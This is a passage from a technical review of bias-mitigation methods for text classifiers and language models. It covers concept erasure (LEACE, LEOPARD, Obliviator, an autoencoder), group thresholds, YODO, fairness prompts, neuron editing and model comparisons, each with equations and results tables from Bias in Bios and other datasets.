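The program rescales the result to length 1. It also adjusts pairs such as "she" and "he" so that they differ only along $\vec{g}$. These words keep their gender component because it is part of their meaning.

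Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2019 that such methods only mask the bias, and that classifiers can still detect it. A single direction may not capture all the information about gender in the embeddings. For example, "nurse" may have no component along $\vec{g}$ and still lie close to "receptionist" and far from "captain".

*Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) tested the method on Bias in Bios with a recurrent network. It also tested "strong" debiasing, which removes the gender component from every word, so that even pairs such as "he" and "she" end up with identical embeddings.

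| Input to the network | Occupation accuracy | Average TPR gap | Accuracy in predicting gender from the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Scrubbed text | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Debiased embeddings | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Strongly debiased embeddings | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

Standard debiasing made the classifier less fair. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, so a biography of median length has only three or four gendered words. In the original embeddings, the neutral words have erratic gender components that obscure the clear signal from the pronouns. Standard debiasing removes this noise but leaves the pronouns unchanged, so gender becomes easier to detect. Prost and colleagues supported this explanation by averaging the gender components of the words in each biography. The averages fit the explanation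 but don't prove it, because the network doesn't weigh all words equally.

Most of the benefit of strong debiasing came from merging the pairs. Merging alone reduced the TPR gap to 8.0 points, while removing the gender direction from all words without merging raised it to 10.3. Merging resembles scrubbing but leaves a pronoun in the sentence, which may be why accuracy hardly fell.

### Linear erasure

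Later methods edit the representation of the whole text. A linear classifier that predicts gender from a representation $x$ has a weight vector $w$. Subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along $w$,

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

makes that classifier useless, since it now gives every text the same score. A new classifier may still find gender in another direction. INLP (iterative nullspace projection, 2020) therefore trains a new classifier after each subtraction and removes its direction too, as Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, describe.

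*LEACE* (2023) replaces this loop with a single formula, based on a theorem about averages. No linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess if, and only if, the groups' average representations coincide:

$$E[X \mid A=a] = E[X \mid A=b]$$

If the two groups have the same average representation, every linear classifier gives them the same average score. For a loss that curves upwards, such as that of logistic regression, a group's average loss cannot be lower than the loss at its average score, so a classifier that gave everyone this score would do at least as well. If the average representations differ, a classifier can do better than giving everyone the same score by shifting its scores slightly along the difference.

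Of all linear edits that make the averages coincide, LEACE changes the representations least:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. If there are two groups whose averages differ by $\delta$, and the data have an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

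$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

LEACE thus removes one direction, where INLP may remove many.

### An example with two numbers

Removing gender also removes part of whatever correlates with it. Suppose each of 100 biographies of surgeons and nurses is represented by two numbers, where $x_1$ is evidence from the work described and $x_2$ records the pronoun.

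| Biographies | Number | $x_1$ (work) | $x_2$ (pronoun) | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 40 | +1 | +1 | 0.4 |
| Female surgeons | 10 | +1 | −1 | 1.6 |
| Male nurses | 10 | −1 | +1 | −1.6 |
| Female nurses | 40 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |

The men's average is (0.6, 1) and the women's is (−0.6, −1). The formula turns each pair of numbers into $(x_1 - 0.6\,x_2,\ 0)$, so both averages become zero. The distance between the average surgeon and the average nurse on the first number shrinks from 2 to 1.28. This 36% loss is the square of the 0.6 correlation between pronoun and occupation.

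If $x_1$ had no error, a classifier could still separate the occupations perfectly after erasure. Suppose instead that $x_1$ is too high or too low by 0.5, with equal probability. Before erasure, the sign of $x_1$ still gives the right occupation every time. After erasure, a male surgeon's score is 0.9 or −0.1 and a female nurse's is 0.1 or −0.9, so the scores overlap. The best single threshold now classifies 80 of the 100 biographies correctly. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier finds all the female surgeons but only half the male ones, so the TPR gap rises from 0 to 50 points.

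This classifier also labels 40% of the men and 20% of the women as surgeons. LEACE makes the groups' average scores equal, but the share of each group that scores above a threshold can still differ. A nonlinear classifier could identify everyone's gender from the score, because no man has the same score as any woman.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that the conflict is general. Suppose men and women in the same occupation have the same average representation, $m_s$ for surgeons and $m_n$ for nurses. If $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the shares of men and women who are surgeons, the men's overall average differs from the women's by

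$$(p_a - p_b)(m_s - m_n)$$

This is zero only if the shares are equal or surgeons and nurses have the same average representation. If the shares differ, linear erasure across the whole dataset must either leave gender detectable within occupations or remove the linear evidence about occupation.

He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each label instead. In the example, it would delete the pronoun and leave $x_1$ unchanged. The classifier would be right every time and have no TPR gap, but guessing gender from occupation would still be right 80% of the time. They tested the idea on face photographs and chest X-rays, not on text. On the X-rays, the new version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy (measured by AUC) that ordinary LEACE had lost.

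Erasure also depends on the population it was fitted to. If someone uses the formula from the example in a country where half the men and half the women are surgeons, the men's average score becomes −0.6 and the women's 0.6, so the edit itself introduces a gender difference. More generally, *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier built on it in every population.

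### Measuring nonlinear dependence

To guard against nonlinear classifiers, a method needs a measure of dependence that detects more than differences between averages. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares all pairs of texts:

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{trace}(K H L H)$$

The matrix $K$ contains the similarity of each pair of representations, often $\exp(-\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, and $L$ contains the similarity of their attribute values, for instance 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The matrix $H$ subtracts averages. HSIC is large when texts with similar representations tend to share the attribute. With a suitable similarity function and unlimited data, it is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. In the example, HSIC stays above zero after LEACE because biographies with a score of 0.4 all belong to men.

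*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure closely related to HSIC. The square of this discrepancy is the sum of the average similarities within each group, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. For an attribute with two values, this square is proportional to HSIC. LEOPARD learns which directions to keep so that the groups' distributions match, and the developer sets how many to keep. It works best when LEACE has first removed the linear information about the attribute.

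Before erasure, one classifier predicted gender from BERT representations of the biographies with 99.4% accuracy, and another predicted occupation with 80.0% accuracy. When LEOPARD kept 150 of the 768 dimensions, accuracy fell to 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for occupation. Always guessing "male" would give 53.5% accuracy for gender.

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a series of small networks instead of choosing directions. In simplified form, each network minimises

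$$\text{HSIC}(Z, A) - \tau_x\,\text{HSIC}(Z, X) - \tau_y\,\text{HSIC}(Z, Y)$$

where $Z$ is the new representation, $X$ the original one, $A$ the attribute and $Y$ the label. The unsupervised version leaves out the last term, so it needs no occupation labels. Between networks, a further step makes the evidence that does not correlate with the attribute easier to use.

Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from representations to near chance. The best earlier method they tested left it 8 points above chance with ordinary BERT representations, and 14 points above chance with BERT fine-tuned on occupations. With representations from DeepSeek, a larger language model, supervised Obliviator lost little occupation accuracy. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off between erasing gender and predicting occupation depends on how a model entangles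 the two, and may not be inherent in the real-world relationship between gender and occupation.

### An autoencoder with gender as a separate input

In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), took a simpler approach. An encoder $e$ turns the original representation $x$ into a new one, and a decoder $d$ tries to reconstruct $x$ from it. The decoder also receives the person's gender $a$. Training minimises

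$$\lVert x - d(e(x), a)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(e(x), a)$$

averaged over the texts. Because the decoder already has the gender, the new representation can omit it, but must retain everything else needed for the reconstruction. The developer needs gender labels for training but no occupation labels.

Simai and colleagues argue that reconstruction preserves information better than the HSIC terms in Obliviator. Multiplying every number in a representation by a tiny constant loses no information, but with a fixed similarity function it drives HSIC towards zero. A method designed to keep HSIC high may therefore favour information that suits the similarity function over useful information.

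| Source of representations | Accuracy in predicting gender after erasure | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56% unsupervised, 61% supervised |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Occupation accuracy with BERT was 80.5% before erasure, so the autoencoder lost about 6 points and supervised Obliviator about 20. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of five training runs, but the team did this for every method. Two other types of classifier, which might have detected gender information that the main one missed, predicted gender from the erased biographies with at most 56.8% accuracy.

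### Testing the independence assumption

If the autoencoder reconstructs $x$ perfectly and the new representation is independent of gender, that representation provably contains all the information in $x$ that is not about gender. The proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of gender.

In Bias in Bios, a representation that identified every occupation perfectly would leak gender, because occupation partly predicts gender. Prost and colleagues list the number of men and women in each occupation (the column headings appear to be swapped, which does not affect the calculation). By their counts, guessing the more common gender in each person's occupation would be right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing "male". The Llama result in the table, a gender accuracy of 63%, is about what the true occupations alone would give.

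Extended to 28 occupations and applied to the same counts, the base-rate bound implies that at least 10% of predictions must be wrong if the classifier is to predict each occupation at the same rate for men and women. Accuracy could still reach about 90%, which is above the 80.5% that BERT reached before erasure, so the base rates alone do not make the 6-point loss unavoidable. This supports the view that much of the loss comes from the model and the erasure method.

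Simai and colleagues also tested the assumption on synthetic data. They generated three numbers per example and an attribute that depended on the first number, and they varied the strength of that dependence. The autoencoder kept leakage at chance level throughout, and the other two numbers remained almost fully recoverable. The first number became harder to recover as the attribute depended on it more, but most of it was still recoverable when the dependence was moderate. In a biography, words typical of both surgeons and men correspond to the first number.

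A permutation test checks independence directly by comparing the measured HSIC with its values after the attribute labels are randomly shuffled. The team applied it to erased representations of tweets, with race as the attribute. The test never detected dependence in 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. In 20 samples of 5,000, it detected dependence 13 times on one task and 10 times on the other. The erasure was therefore incomplete, but the remaining dependence was weak enough that detecting it took thousands of tweets.

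### Whether lower leakage makes decisions fairer

Complete erasure guarantees demographic parity, but not equal true positive rates. In an appendix, Elazar and Goldberg argue that zero leakage also implies equal opportunity and equalized odds in their balanced data. For that to hold, the representation would also have to reveal nothing about race among tweets with the same sentiment, which is the condition Parikh and colleagues studied.

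Suppose each of two groups has 50 positive and 50 negative tweets. A classifier labels every tweet from the first group correctly. In the second group, it labels 30 of the positive tweets and 20 of the negative ones as positive. Each group gets 50 positive labels, so a tweet's label doesn't help predict its group, but the true positive rate is 100% for the first group and 60% for the second.

Saillenfest and Lemberger measured both leakage and TPR gaps on the biographies. FaRM and KRaM are two earlier nonlinear methods.

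| Representation | Accuracy in predicting gender | Occupation accuracy | Root mean square TPR gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 99.4% | 79.5% | 15.6 points | 0.84 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 7.3 points | 0.31 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 6.5 points | 0.09 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD with 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | 8.2 points | 0.01 |
| LEOPARD alone with 10 dimensions | 58.8% | 53.4% | 6.6 points | 0.10 |

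All four methods cut the gap by roughly half or more, but the method with the least leakage left the largest gap. The remaining gaps after LEACE and LEOPARD no longer followed the gender balance of the occupations, so they would not systematically add to existing imbalances. Part of the improvement may reflect worse classification, since these classifiers had lost about a third of their accuracy.

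The 54.1% also understates the leakage. The gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have each occupation, summed over all occupations, fell from 0.57 to 0.29 with this method. Given equal numbers of men and women, someone who saw only the predicted occupations could therefore still identify gender about 57% of the time. With unequal groups, an attacker's accuracy can stay close to that of always guessing the larger group even when some gender information remains.

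A classifier can also become fairer while gender stays easy to recover. The decoder of Simai and colleagues can convert a woman's representation into a man's when given "male" as the gender. When they did this for all the women, an existing occupation classifier based on BERT had an accuracy of 78.2% and a TPR gap of 10.5 points. Shifting the women's representations by the difference between the group averages gave the same accuracy and a gap of 10.9 points. LEOPARD with 250 dimensions left a similar gap, 10.6 points, at an accuracy of 70.1%, though with a differently trained classifier. In another model, Llama 2, newly trained classifiers could still recover the original gender 93.8% of the time after a shift by the difference between averages.

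A developer who wants small TPR gaps should therefore measure them directly. Leakage matters more if the developer plans to share the representations, because nobody can know which classifiers others will build on them. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

### Debiasing a model before fine-tuning

If a developer could remove bias from a pretrained model such as BERT once, everyone who fine-tuned it would benefit. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) tested several of the main methods for doing this and found that none consistently reduced bias in text classifiers when used alone. The methods hid gender information instead of removing it. Each method lowered the bias score on some tests of the pretrained model but not on others, and each test missed bias left by some of the methods. The researchers recommend combining these methods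 with other remedies.

In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) reached a similar conclusion with BERT classifiers for occupation and toxicity. Their changes to the pretrained model barely altered the classifiers' bias. In a regression across occupations, the share of women in the fine-tuning data explained more of the bias than the pretrained model's associations between pronouns and occupations did.

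However, they had replaced the model's weights with random ones or added noise to its embeddings. Neither is a debiasing method, so the experiment doesn't show that a good one would fail. They also cite a 2022 study by Steed and colleagues that found the same as they did, and a 2021 study by Jin and colleagues that found the effects of an intermediate round of fine-tuning designed to reduce bias carried over to later tasks.

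Some of Baksi and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining matters a good deal. Deleting identity terms from the toxicity data reduced bias only in the version of BERT without pretraining. The pretrained version still labelled a text containing only the word "gay" as toxic, presumably because of how people use the word on the web. Deleting words worked better for biographies. Removing the 75 words closest to "he" and "she" in BERT's embeddings reduced the pretrained classifier's bias for every occupation, but equalising the number of men and women in each occupation had no effect.

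The studies disagree partly because they tested different interventions. Jin and colleagues showed that debiasing can survive fine-tuning, but Tokpo and colleagues tested the methods that developers would actually use and found no consistent effect, which is a good reason not to rely on those methods. Fine-tuning on biographies rewards the model for relearning gender from any words that still reveal it. A developer can avoid this by fine-tuning first and erasing gender afterwards, because only the final classifier then remains to be trained. However, every new task then needs its own erasure, and most of the methods that Akbari and colleagues tested removed less gender information from fine-tuned representations.

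### Erasure without attribute labels

All these erasure methods must be fitted on data labeled with each person's attribute. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced these labels with what people write about themselves. Their classifiers predict whether users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, will find another user's answer helpful. Many users have a short profile text that may mention a job, a university or a native language.

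If $x_i$ represents a question with its answer and $h_i$ represents the author's profile text, both centred on their averages, the method computes

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i h_i^\top$$

and finds the directions in $x$ that vary most closely with the profiles. It removes the top 50. An existing method, SAL, does the same with attribute labels in place of $h_i$. A label with two values correlates with only one direction, so SAL can remove far fewer.

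The table gives the TPR gap in points, averaged over three language models, with accuracy in brackets.

| Attribute and site | No erasure | SAL, with labels | Profile texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 (67.4%) | 3.4 (66.8%) | 2.0 (65.1%) |
| Reputation, Stack Overflow | 8.6 (69.2%) | 0.2 (68.4%) | 0.3 (67.5%) |
| Engagement, English | 9.6 (63.6%) | 3.6 (62.2%) | 6.5 (61.7%) |
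| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 (56.7%) | 0.8 (56.1%) | 1.5 (54.3%) |
| Gender, SuperUser | 11.6 (58.8%) | 11.6 (59.1%) | 10.4 (58.1%) |

The profile texts worked about as well as labels for country and reputation on Stack Overflow. Removing 50 random directions had little effect, so the gains depended on which directions the method removed. The comparison with SAL is uneven because the profile method removed more directions. That probably also explains why the profile method usually lost more accuracy.

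The results for gender are weak. On SuperUser, one of the other sites, about 90% of the gap remained, and Stack Overflow had hardly any gap initially. The team inferred gender by matching display names with lists of British baby names, so some labels are probably wrong.

Profiles also contain information that legitimately helps predict whether an answer is helpful. Someone who mentions a degree in linguistics may well write better answers about grammar, using vocabulary that reflects the training. Removing the directions associated with such profiles removes some of the evidence that an answer is helpful. Reputation raises the same problem, because users earn it by writing answers that others find helpful. Labels let the developer choose which attribute to erase, but a profile text mixes nationality and gender with expertise, and the method cannot separate them.

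## Experiments that correct a finished model

Some developers cannot retrain a classifier or edit its representations, because another company supplies the model or retraining costs too much. They can still change how they turn its scores into decisions, how they prompt it, or which model they use.

### A separate threshold for each group

In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed giving each group its own threshold, chosen so that the groups have equal error rates and accuracy stays as high as possible. The table shows the earlier recruiter example, in which only the women's threshold changes and the classifier always finds 54 of the 60 male engineers.

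| Women's threshold | Female engineers found | Women wrongly marked | TPR gap | False positive rate gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as men's | 12 of 20 | 4 | 30 points | 5 points | 89% |
| Slightly lower | 15 of 20 | 7 | 15 points | 1.25 points | 89% |
| Lower still | 18 of 20 | 12 | 0 points | 5 points | 88% |

Closing the TPR gap finds 6 more female engineers but wrongly marks 8 more women as engineers, which lowers accuracy by one percentage point. The recruiter's list of women also becomes less reliable. Of the 30 women on it, 18 are engineers (60%), compared with 12 of 16 (75%) before the change.

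A threshold doesn't change the order of the scores within a group. If many female engineers score lower than women in other jobs, the recruiter can find those engineers only by accepting many false positives. A remedy that improves the scores could avoid some of these errors.

The method also requires the recruiter to know each person's gender when making the decision. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 for men and 0.35 for women. A biography that scores 0.40 then passes if its subject is a woman but not a man. The TPR gap closes, but the decision depends explicitly on gender for everyone who scores between the two thresholds.

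This creates a legal problem in hiring. Section 703(l) of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, added in 1991, forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts would have to decide whether scoring a CV with a classifier counts as such a test, but an employer who set a lower threshold for women would be taking a clear risk. The rule does not cover comment moderation, where the relevant group is often the one the comment mentions and the software can usually identify it from the text.

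### Thresholds compared with other remedies

Researchers have often treated group thresholds as a crude baseline. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two mistakes made the method look worse than it is. Earlier comparisons usually set the thresholds to make error rates exactly equal, while the competing methods allowed some difference between groups and so kept more accuracy. The competing methods also sometimes started from a better model.

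To correct the first mistake, they measure how far a classifier is from equalized odds by the larger of its gaps in true and false positive rates:

$$r = \max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b, Y=y)\right|$$

In the recruiter's table, the limit $r$ falls from 30 points to 15 and then to 5. For each limit, the program finds the most accurate thresholds that stay within it, so any two methods can be compared at the same level of fairness.

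They correct the second mistake with a step they call unprocessing. They take a model trained to be fair and choose the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness, which shows how good the underlying scores are. They then take the model that is most accurate after this step and set its thresholds for every level of $r$.

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models using four ordinary model types and five fairness methods. On each dataset, a single model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat the other 1,000 at every level of fairness. Some fairness methods reached higher accuracy than ordinary training, but they can use far more computation. One took about ten times as long to train.

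All the data were tabular, mostly from the US census. According to a theorem in the 2016 paper, group thresholds are close to optimal if the model's scores are close to the best possible ones, and Cruz and Hardt think standard methods produce such scores on tabular data. The same may not be true of text. If a toxicity classifier gives "I am a gay man" a high score, that score is far from the true probability, and retraining the classifier on better data might help more than any threshold could.

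Another result on tabular data suggests that thresholds can reduce bias with little loss of accuracy. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, found that enforcing demographic parity with a separate threshold for each group lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points on three datasets. However, ordinary models had gaps between groups of only about 1 to 4 points on these datasets, so there was little to correct.

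### One model with an adjustable trade-off

A developer who doesn't know people's gender at decision time could train several models with fairness penalties of different strengths. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, replace these with one model, YODO, whose users choose the strength after training. They give the network two complete sets of weights, $\omega_1$ for accuracy and $\omega_2$ for fairness, and mix them:

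$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\omega_1 + \alpha\,\omega_2$$

For each batch of training examples, the program draws a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, makes predictions with the mixed weights, and reduces

$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{fair}} + \beta\, L_{\text{reg}}$$

Here $L_{\text{fair}}$ is the difference between the groups' average scores, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ is a penalty for the two sets of weights pointing in the same direction. Every mixture therefore gets some training at its own level of fairness. Mixing two separately trained networks does not work. Han and colleagues found that the error rate rose sharply when the two were mixed equally.

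The model needs twice the memory of an ordinary one and took 36% longer to train on average. On one employment dataset, it took 4.25 seconds to train. A model with a single fixed trade-off took 3.53 seconds, so training 100 of them would take nearly six minutes.

Han and colleagues also tested YODO on a large collection of public comments, with the gender or race mentioned in the comment as the sensitive attribute. BERT turned each comment into a representation, which a small network with two sets of weights classified. As they raised $\alpha$, the error rate rose gradually and the demographic parity gap shrank. They drew the whole trade-off curve with one model, while each of the other methods needed 20.

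The toxicity results do not include TPR gaps. If comments about one group are toxic more often in the test data, part of the gap that YODO removes reflects real differences in toxicity. As with LEACE, groups with equal average scores can still have unequal shares of comments above a threshold.

In a separate comparison, Han and colleagues found that group thresholds gave a less smooth curve and covered a narrower range than YODO. This seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt, but they used an optimisation program to find the best thresholds, while Han's team moved each group's threshold in steps of 0.05, which makes a jagged curve likely. YODO's clearer advantage is that it does not need the sensitive attribute after training.

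### Fairness prompts on biographies

Many users of language models cannot change the weights or see the scores, so they try to reduce bias through the prompt. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three such prompts on a smaller version of Bias in Bios, using two open models released in 2024, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion).

The simplest prompt tells the model to be fair. A self-debiasing prompt tells it to explain which answers rely on invalid assumptions before it chooses one. Causality-guided prompting, as Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Bias after Prompting*, presents the question first with neutral placeholders for certain terms and then with the original terms.

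| Prompt | Llama 3.1, accuracy | Llama 3.1, root mean square TPR gap | Llama 3.2, accuracy | Llama 3.2, root mean square TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.4% | 28.5 points | 71.5% | 25.6 points |
| Instruction to be fair | 73.7% | 28.9 points | 70.5% | 30.9 points |
| Self-debiasing | 76.5% | 25.9 points | 70.7% | 30.2 points |
| Causality-guided | 77.1% | 30.4 points | 54.9% | 29.1 points |

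None of the prompts reduced the gap in both models. With Llama 3.1, the causality-guided prompt raised accuracy by 4.7 points but widened the gap by 1.9 points. A developer who checked only accuracy would have thought it was the best of the three prompts. Accuracy and the gap can easily increase together. If a prompt helps a model recognise 95% of female nurses instead of 80%, and it still recognises 70% of male nurses, accuracy rises and the TPR gap grows from 10 to 25 points.

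A simple average of the gaps can also mislead, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With Llama 3.2, the causality-guided prompt reduced the overall difference between men's and women's true positive rates from 4.5 to 1.2 points, but the root mean square gap, in which opposite gaps don't cancel, rose to 29.1.

The small changes in the table may be due to chance. Some occupations have few men or few women, so a handful of predictions can move their gaps by many points. The 0.4-point increase when Llama 3.1 was told to be fair is therefore weak evidence that the instruction did harm, though it clearly didn't help much.

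### Why bias persists after prompting

Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether a language model's original biases survive prompting. They used sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun refers to. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They did this once by comparing the probabilities the model gave to each continuation of the sentence, and once with a multiple-choice prompt.

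Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models tested. Biases also carried over in a question-answering task, with correlations of at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion. This is probably because a prompt changes the input but not the weights. In an initial analysis, the parts of the network that direct attention between words behaved much the same with and without the prompt.

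A high correlation means that the same occupations remain the most biased, but the size of the bias can still change. In the largest model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the prompt reduced the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, while the correlation was 0.94.

The choice of examples in the prompt had a moderate effect on bias. Without examples, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had an average bias of 27.8%. With 100 examples that followed stereotypes, the bias rose to 30.6%, and with 100 that contradicted them, it fell to 20.6%. A balanced set reduced it to 18.3%, but accuracy on the unambiguous sentences fell from 94.9% to 83.1%. Bias was lowest, at 15.1%, when the examples contradicted stereotypes most often for the occupations where the model was most biased.

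Instructions to avoid bias reduced the bias only to 25.8%, and self-debiasing raised it slightly, to 29.0%. The causality-guided prompt cut it much further, to 5.7%, but lowered accuracy to 90.3%. Prompts that contradicted the relevant stereotypes, for example by stating that most flutists are men and most drummers are women, cut the bias to 9.3% and raised accuracy to 96.0%. Neutral statements such as "all people are alive" had almost no effect, so the content of the added sentence mattered.

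Neither approach was reliable across models. The causality-guided prompt left correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 with the original bias in the other three models. Contradicting stereotypes requires the user to know them, and in Llama 3 it partly reversed the bias. The causality-guided prompt succeeded with pronouns in the smaller Llama 3, but with biographies it widened the root mean square TPR gap in both models that Lin and colleagues tested.

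### Editing neurons linked to bias

Someone with access to a model's weights can look inside it for the source of the bias. Lin and colleagues edit the inputs to the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into probabilities for the next word. They first find words that lead the model to predict a person's group with high confidence, such as "nurturing" and "cheerleader" for gender. They then estimate how much each neuron contributes to these predictions.

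Their "forward" method uses entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty that is low when the model strongly favours one group. If $\bar{h}_j$ is the normal activation of neuron $j$, its score is

$$\bar{h}_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial h_j}\left[\frac{1}{H(p(d \mid t\,\bar{h}_j))}\right] dt$$

where $p$ gives the model's probabilities for the groups $d$. The integral gradually turns the neuron up from zero to its normal level and adds up the effect on the model's confidence. The "backward" method names the group in the sentence instead, and measures how much this changes the stereotyped words that the model predicts. Both methods then fix the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value.

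| Edit | Llama 3.1, accuracy | Llama 3.1, root mean square TPR gap | Llama 3.2, accuracy | Llama 3.2, root mean square TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 28.5 points | 71.5% | 25.6 points |
| Earlier neuron method | 71.4% | 27.8 points | 72.0% | 25.1 points |
| Forward | 73.4% | 26.4 points | 77.3% | 14.9 points |
| Backward | 71.2% | 6.5 points | 75.0% | 10.5 points |

The backward method reduced the gap far more than any prompt did, and in Llama 3.2 it also raised accuracy. In Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 71.6% for men but fell from 76.4% to 70.6% for women, so part of the reduction in the gap came from classifying women's biographies less accurately.

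Lin and colleagues searched for the best share of the final layer's input neurons to fix, between 10% and 40%. These shares are large, and a model that gave random answers would also show little bias. To test whether the choice of neurons mattered, they fixed random ones instead. On a pronoun task, this left a gap of about 26 points between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers in Llama 3.1, compared with 5 points for the forward method. The scores are therefore useful for finding neurons that matter. Lin and colleagues did not report this test for the biographies.

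### Correcting only some toxicity judgements

Correcting every output costs money and may worsen good predictions. *When to Invoke* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced FairToT, which is meant to correct toxicity judgements only when they seem unfair. The program replaces the group mentioned in a comment with a placeholder and uses a language model to estimate the probability that the comment is hateful. It then inserts different groups and measures how much each one changes the probability.

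Let $\theta^S$ be the variance of these movements across groups for one sentence. For each group, the program also calculates how much the movements vary across sentences, and averages the results to get $\theta^E$. It asks for a correction if

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\min(\theta^S,\, 0.25)}{0.25} + \frac{1}{2}\,\theta^E \;\geq\; 0.35$$

The correction prompt tells the model to ignore which group the sentence names and to give all versions of the sentence nearly equal probabilities. In an illustration, the probability changes from 0.88 to 0.72 for Black people, from 0.69 to 0.71 for white people, and from 0.82 to 0.73 for immigrants.

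However, the rule would not normally correct this sentence. The variance of the three original probabilities is 0.006, which adds only 0.013 to the left-hand side. For the left-hand side to reach 0.35, $\theta^E$ would have to be about 0.67, but its highest reported value before correction was 0.24. The rule corrects a sentence only when some groups receive very high probabilities and others very low ones.

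With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, the average variance within a sentence was between 0.028 and 0.120 before correction and about 0.00007 afterwards. But the prompt includes an instruction to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 in turn to otherwise equal probabilities. The variance of those three numbers is 0.000067, so the result mainly shows that the model followed the instruction.

Ren and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and all their test sentences were hateful, so a model that gave every sentence a probability of 0.5 would have looked perfectly fair. The prompt is also based on the assumption that the group never affects the meaning, but it can, as Garg and colleagues' example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" shows. The method saves less computation than its purpose suggests, because the program has to score every version of a comment before deciding whether to correct it.

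### Choosing among models

If several models can do the same job, a developer can simply choose a fairer one. Kher and colleagues compared 16 open language models on 30,000 biographies from Bias in Bios. Each model received a biography and a list of the 28 occupations, without worked examples, and had to choose one. The gap is half the sum of the differences between the shares of men and women that the model assigns to each occupation:

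$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\left|P(\hat{Y}=c \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=c \mid A=b)\right|$$

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in predicted occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 74.6% | 23.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.1% | 24.6 points |
| Phi3.5-mini | 67.4% | 21.6 points |
| Gemma2-2B | 66.9% | 27.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 20.7 points |
| Mistral-7B | 65.2% | 24.7 points |
| Phi4-mini | 65.0% | 22.6 points |
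| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.6% | 24.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.9% | 24.7 points |
| Gemma3-4B | 60.7% | 22.3 points |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 28.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 25.7 points |
| Gemma3-1B | 49.9% | 22.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.1% | 28.3 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.7% | 13.3 points |
| SmolLM2-360M | 13.9% | 24.3 points |

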